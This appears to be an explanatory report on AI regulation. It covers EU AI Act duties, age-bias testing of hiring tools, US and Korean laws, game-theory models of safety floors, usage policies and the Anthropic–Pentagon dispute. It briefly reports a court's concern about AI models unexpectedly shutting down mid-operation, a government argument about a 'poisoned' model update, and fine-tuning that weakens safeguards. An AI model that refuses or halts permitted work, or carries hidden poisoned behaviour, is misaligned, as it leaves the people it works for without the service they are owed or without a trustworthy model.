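Under the EU AI Act, only the authorities are entitled to a model provider's test results. A company that builds a tool on the model could argue that it is owed more than the Act's minimum list of information, since Article 53 also requires the provider to give customers information that lets them comply with the Act. The provider could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets.

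The toolmaker can also rely on Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. A bank can negotiate such an agreement, but a firm with six employees will probably have to accept the model provider's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. On its face, the requirement also covers open-weight general-purpose models, because the open-source exemption doesn't apply to them. It is hard to see how that would work for a firm that simply downloaded one.

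A company that builds a system on a general-purpose AI model can complain to the European Commission if the model's provider gives it too little information. Under the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must show that it has built on the model, give reasons for the complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones, which may discourage a firm that depends on the provider from complaining.

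The employer can't use this channel because it hasn't built a system. The general complaint form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes complaints about a model provider's duties, so an employer that suspects the model is at fault has to persuade the toolmaker to complain.

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the toolmaker and then the authorities. Article 26 doesn't require it to tell the model's provider, whose name it may not know. The provider will learn of the fault only if the toolmaker or an authority passes the report on, even if many other hiring tools use the same model.

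### What an employer can test from outside

An employer can test a CV-screening tool for age bias without access to the model or knowledge of how it works. It could take 200 past applicants' CVs, copy each one with a later graduation year, run both versions and compare the scores. If the versions with later dates consistently score higher, the tool is reacting to age or something close to it. The test would miss reactions to subtler signs of age, such as outdated job titles.

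The other method compares results for real applicants. Suppose that 100 of the 400 applicants are over 50, and that two of them reach the shortlist of 20. The selection rate is 2% for the older group and 6% for the 300 younger applicants. Even if age had no effect and everyone were equally qualified, two or fewer older applicants would reach the shortlist about one time in twelve by chance. An employer that fills two such jobs a year would therefore need a long time to be confident that age was affecting selection.

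To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, an employer would also need sensitive personal data, which EU law normally restricts. The July 2026 amendments let deployers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the preamble, deployers can cause bias themselves.

The employer can't find the cause of the bias or fix it. The bias could come from the model's training, the toolmaker's prompt or the employer's own job description. The employer can rewrite the description and run the test again, but it can't see the prompt or retrain the model. It also can't keep using an old version of the model once the provider retires it. As a last resort, the employer can switch the tool off.

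### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Its preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish the standards.

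- **2 August 2026:** National authorities gained their enforcement powers, and the disclosure duties in Article 50 began to apply.
- **2 December 2026:** Extra time ran out for generative systems already on the market in August. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, their providers now have to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content.
- **2 December 2027:** The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, education and credit.
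- **2 August 2028:** They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 50 applies whether or not a use is high-risk. A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This covers both a chatbot that conducts first interviews and a cartoon-owl chatbot that tells bedtime stories, though a young child may not understand the notice. Suppliers of generative systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on these duties less than two weeks before they took effect.

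According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, and the omnibus clarified its scope. In general, such a system stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A toolmaker therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. For any product built on a model that its provider updates every few months, an important question is whether replacing the model would count as a significant design change.

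Until then, applicants have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say that further guidance will follow on what providers and deployers must do.

### Colorado, South Korea and Texas

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that took an approach similar to the EU's, but the state abandoned it before it took effect. The law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk programmes and carry out annual impact assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that he was "maybe a little bit ahead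 of my time" with the earlier one.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education and similar matters. Deployers must notify people beforehand, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). The law drops the earlier duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

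A small employer can meet most of these duties without understanding the model. But the duties only help applicants individually. A rejected applicant can find out why the tool scored her badly and have a person review the decision. She can't see whether the tool scored most people over 50 badly, and the new law doesn't require anyone to check.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes AI used in hiring, among other uses, as "high-impact". Its duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses a hiring tool generally counts as a "user", and the law gives users more protections than duties. Minbyun, an association of South Korean human-rights lawyers, objected that these protected users are often hospitals and financial companies, while patients and borrowers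 get little protection. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse result for one group isn't enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

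The Texas law applies to an employer that told its tool to reject older applicants, if the attorney general can find evidence of that intent. It does not cover an employer that never checked its tool for bias, which is probably more common. Earlier discrimination laws may still apply to that employer, but only after somebody notices a pattern in its rejections.

| | What the employer must do | Who must look for bias before use |
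|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, inform people, report incidents | The toolmaker |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notify, keep records, explain, correct data, offer human review | Nobody |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | Little, if it only uses the tool | The toolmaker, as part of managing risks |
| Texas, since January 2026 | Avoid intentional discrimination | Nobody |
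| New York City, since July 2023 | Have the tool audited, publish a summary, notify applicants | An independent auditor |

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on whether deployers comply, because the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the example above, the older applicants' ratio would be 2% divided by 6%, or 0.33. However, the law requires ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity, so the audit would miss this problem. The law also sets no minimum ratio.

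Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and so publish nothing. Outsiders then can't tell whether the employer is obeying the law or ignoring it, which is what the study's title refers to.

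In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints will receive few of them.

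The EU's rules avoid one of these weaknesses because they classify a tool by its purpose, so an employer can't escape them by playing down the score's role in its decisions. They share another weakness, because employers will mostly judge for themselves whether their monitoring is adequate. The EU database should at least let authorities find the hiring tools on the market, but private employers don't have to register that they use one.

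### Duties that small employers can't meet

Small firms object that such laws require them to supervise technology that its own makers don't fully understand. EU lawmakers have partly accepted this. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, they acknowledge that compliance was more burdensome than expected and extend some concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones. The Act also caps fines for small firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while the cap for large companies is the higher of the two.

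The argument for placing duties on the organisation using a model is that nobody else knows the setting. The maker of a tool that ranks graduate job applicants can't see that a recruiter has stopped reading past the tenth name, or that a manager has begun using the tool to hire senior engineers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties partly by who controls and can foresee a risk and who benefits from the system. The employer benefits by saving weeks of reading, and it controls how far it relies on the ranking.

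Each argument is right about different duties. A small firm can tell applicants about the tool, keep logs, give a recruiter time to disagree with it and switch it off, and no other company can do these things for it. But a small firm usually can't detect a statistical bias, as the example of the 20 interviews shows. The toolmaker is much better placed to do so, because with 500 customers like this employer it would have 200,000 applications to analyse, and a gap between 2% and 6% would be unmistakable. New York's rules already allow employers to rely on an audit of pooled data in some circumstances.

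Pooling employers' results can hide a fault that only one employer has, such as a job description that asks for "digital natives". It also works only if employers send their results to the toolmaker. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires them to inform the toolmaker "where relevant", which is vague, so a sensible toolmaker would put the details in its contract.

A small firm that pastes CVs into a general chat assistant has no hiring-software company to do the compliance work for it. If the assistant's terms clearly exclude hiring, then from December 2027 the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. It has all the duties of a specialist software company but no right to help from the assistant's supplier. The firm would be much better off buying a hiring tool from a company that has done the compliance work, or having its staff review the CVs themselves.

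## How a rule on one company changes another's safety effort

When a law requires the maker of a hiring tool to meet a safety standard, the company that built the model inside the tool may do less safety work, because it knows the toolmaker must make up for what it skips. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out when this would leave the finished product less safe than having no rule.

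### The game

In the game, one company, the provider, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the "specialist," adapts it for one field. The specialist corresponds to a modifier or system provider, such as the hiring toolmaker, not to the employer or the person typing requests.

The same researchers had already studied this pair without a regulator, in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023). There the companies agree how to share the revenue and then take turns improving the product. Some specialists contribute, some sell the provider's work without improving it, and some stay out of the market. The 2025 paper adds safety and a regulator. In its simplest version, safety is a single number and the game runs as follows:

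1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The provider brings the model to safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀².
3. The specialist raises it to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)².
4. The product earns r × b₁. The provider gets a share d of this and the specialist gets the rest.

Each further improvement costs more than the last because the costs are squared. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers will pay for safety, so revenue rises with it. Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing.

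The easiest way to solve the game is to start with the last move. By the time the specialist chooses, the provider's level is fixed. A little more safety earns the specialist (1 − d)r per unit and costs it 2c₁(b₁ − b₀) per unit, so without a floor it stops where the two are equal:

b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)r / 2c₁

The specialist therefore adds the same amount whatever the provider has done. The provider can rely on this, so it weighs only its own share of the extra revenue, dr, against its own extra cost, 2c₀b₀. Its best choice is:

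b₀ = dr / 2c₀

Suppose the regulator sets a floor f for the specialist. According to the paper's Proposition 3.1, the specialist chooses f or the level it would have chosen without the rule, whichever is higher. It leaves the market if complying would lose it money, which happens when b₀ is below f − √((1 − d)rf / c₁).

Under Proposition 3.2, the provider has two options. It can continue as before, or it can do the least that meets its own floor and keeps the specialist willing to stay. It picks whichever pays more, or withdraws if neither is worthwhile.

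### A floor that lowers safety

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally, so d = 1/2. Without rules, the provider chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

A floor of 0.4 on the specialist lowers the product's safety, which was already above 0.4. If the provider does nothing, the specialist must now reach 0.4 alone, and it still makes a small profit by doing so. The provider then collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, without investing. This is more than the 0.1875 it gets when it invests, so it stops investing and final safety falls to 0.4.

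The provider couldn't have done this without the floor. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the provider would have received 0.125.

By doing nothing, the provider earns f/2, which is more than 0.1875 whenever f is above 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety to the floor itself. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. The propositions give these results for different rules:

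| Rule | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

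In the game, a strict safety floor on the specialist alone doubles safety, but the provider takes all the profit and does just enough to keep the specialist in business. A real specialist with any cost that the game omits would probably leave the market.

With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without rules. A promise between them wouldn't achieve this. Suppose the provider went to 0.5 in return for the specialist's promise to go to 1. When its turn came, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25). That would leave the provider with 0.125, so it wouldn't make the deal. The two floors hold both companies to the deal, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". A contract that specified the final safety level might also work, if the companies could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

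### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems about this version of the game. Both hold for any split of the revenue that gives each company something:

- There is always some floor on the specialist, below the safety level the companies would reach without rules, that makes the product less safe.
- There is always some pair of floors, slightly above the levels the companies would choose for themselves, that raises safety and leaves both better off. In the example, floors of 0.3 for the provider and 0.6 for the specialist would give each company 0.21.

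The first theorem means that a weak rule on the companies using a model can reduce safety, but some weak rules are harmless, such as the floor of 0.3 in the table. A floor at or above the level that companies already reach can't reduce safety in this game, so it would help a regulator to find out how safe products are before choosing a minimum.

The range of harmful floors also depends on the provider's share of the revenue. In the example, harmful floors run from 0.45 to 0.5 if the provider gets 20%, and start at about 0.3 if it gets 80%.

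In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They compare the provider's work to a base camp from which specialists climb. If the law sets the height the specialists must reach, the provider can pitch the camp lower. Backfiring still occurs whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without rules, as long as work on either safety or performance doesn't raise the cost of the other too much.

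The researchers also solved one such game for 105,651 combinations of floors. Rules on both companies could backfire if the provider's floor was too low, but rules on the provider alone never did. The same problem occurs in the simpler example, where floors of 0.1 for the provider and 0.45 for the specialist result in a final safety of 0.45.

### What the game leaves out

The game leaves out malicious users. Both companies in it want some safety because customers will pay for it, as parents will for bedtime stories that don't frighten their children. But someone who wants help with a weapon would rather have a model that never refuses. The game also assumes that a specialist can only add to the provider's safety work, although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

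**Harms that buyers don't pay to avoid.** An employer may not pay extra for a hiring tool that treats older applicants fairly, because the applicants bear most of the harm from unfair treatment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that organisations that bear only a fraction of the social cost of AI's mistakes check too little, and in the extreme case not at all. If companies would invest nothing in some kind of safety without a rule, a weak rule can't reduce their investment. Weak rules therefore risk backfiring mainly where customers already pay for some safety, and a weak rule against age bias might be better than no rule.

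**Imperfect enforcement.** In the game, a specialist either meets its floor or leaves the market. Suppose instead that the provider trusts the floor of 0.4 and stops investing, but the specialist ignores the floor and adds only its usual 0.25. Final safety is then 0.25, half of what it was without the rule. A provider that expected the specialist to cheat would keep investing, so this happens only if the rule looks stricter than it is. New York City's audit law is one such rule. Similar incentives arise when courts award damages, since a company that faces no liability will tend to under-invest in prevention, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

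The specialist can't switch providers in this setup. In a real market, a provider that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival whose model needed less fixing. This would make the rule less likely to backfire, at least where customers can compare models before they buy.

### A game in which weak rules do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) disputes the backfiring result. Its game has one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model in their chatbots. The provider first pays for safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to train the model further, and competes for customers. Unsafe answers cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation.

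In this game, a safety floor on the firms never lowers anyone's investment. If the firms would have met the floor anyway, nothing changes. If it requires more than they would have invested, the provider invests at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. How the provider is paid seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the provider takes a share of the revenue, so the specialist alone pays for any work the provider stops doing. In Tsoy's game, the fee depends on what a firm has left after its safety costs, so a provider that leaves more work undone earns a lower fee.

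In the worked example, the rule no longer backfires if the provider gets half of what remains after the specialist's safety costs. Without a rule, the provider still chooses 0.25, but the specialist now adds 0.5 because the provider in effect pays half of its costs. Final safety is 0.75 and the provider earns 0.1875. If the regulator then sets a floor of 0.7 for the specialist, the provider would earn only 0.105 by doing nothing, so it still chooses 0.25. It does the same under every floor below 0.75.

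Real contracts probably include both kinds. A bank that negotiates its own terms could demand a discount for a model that needs a lot of extra work. A six-person software firm usually pays the list price, which doesn't fall when the firm's compliance costs rise. A rule therefore seems more likely to backfire when a provider's customers are small, although the provider would lose them if the extra work became too expensive.

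The two games also give different predictions about rules on providers. In the first, the specialist always adds the same amount, so raising the provider's level by 0.1 makes the product safer by 0.1. In Tsoy's game, firms aim for a particular level of safety. When the provider does more, they do less, and the product gets no safer until the provider alone has passed their target. A modest rule on the provider might then only shift safety work from the firms to the provider. That could still be worthwhile, because one provider's work benefits all its customers, while each firm's work benefits only itself. Tsoy finds that providers may under-invest because the fees don't fully reward them for the benefit to every firm.

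When Tsoy considers rival providers, fees fall but investment in safety does not, provided that switching costs are high enough to keep the providers in business. This suggests that competition may protect safety less than one might hope. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement too, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so neither game is a good guide to rules against biological weapons.

### Other side effects, and the evidence

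*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* finds a similar side effect from policies that push down the prices of AI products. These policies can give the firms selling the products less reason to invest in fine-tuning, which lowers quality. The paper covers quality in general, not safety floors.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the fine-tuning game to exemptions for open-source models, like the EU's. The regulator in the game sets how open a model must be to qualify and how much it costs a provider not to qualify. The model's existing quality determines which of these affects the provider's decision more. The paper also describes work by Xu and colleagues in which partial openness leads the first specialists in a market to limit their fine-tuning so that later rivals have less to build on. This leaves everyone,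 including consumers, worse off than with a closed model.

Qiu and colleagues compared their game's predictions with real releases. The game predicts that providers will open up weaker models and keep stronger ones closed, and the releases roughly fit this pattern, with better models having more closed components. But a company that simply wanted to protect its most valuable product would do the same. The comparison also doesn't test whether providers cut their safety work when the law regulates their customers.

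There is little direct evidence on how a rule on one company changes another's safety effort. Laufer and colleagues built a mathematical model because they consider it "prohibitive" to test each way of regulating in practice. A direct test would need data on a provider's safety work before and after a rule on its customers took effect, preferably with the same data for a similar provider whose customers faced no such rule. Wright and colleagues' study of New York City's audit law doesn't provide this data, because it covered what employers published and not what their suppliers did to prevent bias.

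## Usage policies and whom they bind

Providers can restrict what people do with their models without waiting for lawmakers. Many publish a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers must accept to get access. The policy can cover uses that no statute does, and the provider can change it at any time. But it binds only some of the people who can cause harm, and the provider decides how strictly to enforce it.

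### How a company's rule becomes binding

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes two ways to give such a policy legal force. A provider can include the policy in its terms of service, so that a customer who violates it breaks a contract. A provider that publishes its model's weights can put the restrictions in the copyright licence for those weights. Many providers also list unsuitable uses in a model card, an information sheet about the model, but model cards aren't enforceable contracts.

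Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of other companies' products. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a company builds a children's app on Claude. The company has accepted Anthropic's terms, but the parents who install the app may have accepted only the company's terms, and the six-year-old who uses it hasn't accepted any.

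Anthropic therefore influences those users mainly through the company. If a parent got the owl to write phishing emails, Anthropic could restrict the company's access, which gives the company a reason to copy Anthropic's prohibitions into its own terms and remove the parent. A cloud company that resells the model adds another intermediary. Klyman found that custom contracts with such partners often contain use restrictions, but that it was unclear how far they altered the provider's own policy.

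The penalties in Anthropic's policy all concern access. The company may warn users, slow or limit their use, suspend them or end their access. Losing access could ruin a firm whose only product runs on Claude, but a fraudster can open an account with another provider. Anthropic could also sue a user for breach of contract, but a fraud victim usually couldn't, because the victim isn't a party to the contract.

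Usage policies also affect people who never read them, because providers build their models to fit the policies. For someone who wants help with a weapon, a model's refusal matters far more than the contract. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes removing some forbidden material from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests.

### Three tiers in Anthropic's policy

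The first tier of Anthropic's policy applies to every user and every use. Its 15 headings include weapons, critical infrastructure, fraud and sexual content. Some of the bans repeat the criminal law, but others go further. Customers may not use Claude for erotic fiction or for software that helps the police decide whom to investigate, though both are legal in many countries. A ban on training other AI models on Claude's output without permission also protects Anthropic from competitors.

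The second tier allows, with conditions, uses that can seriously affect someone's life. It lists 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change Claude's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. Separate rules cover machinery that Claude controls without human approval. Somebody must be able to stop the machinery at any time, and limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model.

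Ranking job applicants falls into this tier. An employer whose recruiter reads only the top of the list would probably break the policy, because nobody would have meaningfully reviewed the rejection of applicants lower down. The AI Act's duty of human oversight doesn't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so for now Anthropic's contract requires more of a European employer on this point than the Act does. But a rejected applicant probably can't enforce the contract. Anthropic would also struggle to notice the breach, since a request to rank CVs doesn't show how far down the list the recruiter reads.

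The third tier adds rules for particular kinds of product. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Products for children, such as the owl, must follow extra guidelines. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent is responsible for what it does through browsers, tools and connected systems. This rule is strict, since the person who sets an agent's goal often doesn't choose how the agent pursues it.

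### One request for legal advice

Suppose a tenant who has received an eviction notice asks Claude how much notice the law requires. The answer is general information, which Anthropic exempts from the second tier. If Claude advises the tenant on whether to fight the eviction, or drafts a reply for the tenant to sign, it is giving legal advice to an individual.

A company that offers tenants letters written with Claude must have a qualified person check each letter before the tenant gets it. That person needs a licence if local law requires one. The company must also tell the tenant that AI helped write the letter. A lawyer who uses Claude only for research and then writes the advice herself has neither duty under the policy.

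The policy is less clear about tenants who ask Claude about their own cases. The second tier applies to "anyone" who uses Claude for such a recommendation, which could mean that tenants need a qualified person to check an answer they have already received. Anthropic presumably didn't intend this, since the rule makes sense only when one person advises another.

Other providers draw the line differently:

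- **OpenAI:** The October 2025 version of its policy forbade tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The company with the letter service would need a lawyer here too.
- **Google:** The December 2024 version of its policy forbade misleading claims of expertise in fields such as law that were meant to deceive. A service that was open about being software would not obviously break that rule.
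- **Meta:** Its technical report on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, lists unqualified legal advice among the risks that its safety training was meant to reduce. Klyman matches this to the restrictions in the model's licence. Meta has no view of what people do with a downloaded copy, so it would probably learn of an unqualified legal service only if somebody complained.

The company could therefore change what it owes the tenant by changing the model behind its service. The tenant would probably never know.

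### What 30 developers banned in 2024

In April 2024, Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. He read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it banned, 127 in all. Anthropic's policy banned 69 of these uses, OpenAI's and Cohere's banned 46 each, and that of Writer, a smaller company, banned 14.

| Banned use | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
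|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Child harm or sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Klyman counted a ban only if the policy used nearly the same words as the category, so a general ban on illegal activity wouldn't count as a ban on weapons. The 23 developers without a counted weapons ban therefore didn't necessarily allow people to build weapons. A long list of bans isn't necessarily strict, since one broad sentence can forbid more than ten narrow ones.

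The variation in usage policies still causes trouble for companies that build on these models. A firm that switches providers to save money may find that the new provider's policy bans its product. Standard licences reduce the problem among open models. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face that used the Llama 2 licence.

He also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a policy with 69 bans stops more harm than one with 14. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and block useful work. Anthropic's current policy, for example, forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation, so an independent researcher who wants to check them needs Anthropic's permission.

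### What the law does with these policies

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models. According to Klyman, the Act doesn't require them to ban any particular use or enforce the bans they have. In similar voluntary commitments to the US government, AI companies promised to report publicly which uses of their models were appropriate and which weren't.

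China goes further, with measures adopted in July 2023 that require providers of generative AI services to warn, restrict or cut off anyone who uses them illegally. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including false information and subversion of state power. The value of a duty to enforce a usage policy depends on the policy, and in China the state largely dictates its contents, so the same mechanism can be used to remove dissidents as well as fraudsters.

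In the EU, a usage policy can also affect who carries the duties for a high-risk system, because one test in the Commission's draft guidelines is whether the supplier has consistently excluded the high-risk use. Anthropic's policy allows use in hiring under certain conditions, so by the draft's reasoning Anthropic could become the provider of a high-risk system when employers use its chat app to rank applicants. The draft may thus encourage providers to ban such uses outright instead of setting careful conditions.

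### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The US military needed such an arrangement because the general policy bans work on weapons and many kinds of surveillance. The resulting dispute produced the most detailed public record so far of how a usage policy works in practice. Much of that record is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

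American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department raised no security concern about these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

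That autumn, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

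Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

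### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it, couldn't see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but later relied on the risk that the company would supply a "poisoned" update.

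Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed it to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but stressed that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also accepted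 that Anthropic shapes Claude through training and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Did no harm that the court could remedy, since Anthropic responded later |

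Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Claude remains excluded from the Department's supply chain, but other agencies may use it and defence contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's decision was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

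### Should a company limit what a government may lawfully do?

The government's main argument is that a supplier should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. case. The brief argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or place conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

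Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's answer during an attack. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority nonetheless took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

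Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them. This is the stronger of Anthropic's two arguments, because a provider knows its model's failures better than its customers do. An aircraft manufacturer that refused to certify a plane for a manoeuvre wouldn't be taking over the air force's command, although the air force might reasonably want to test the plane itself.

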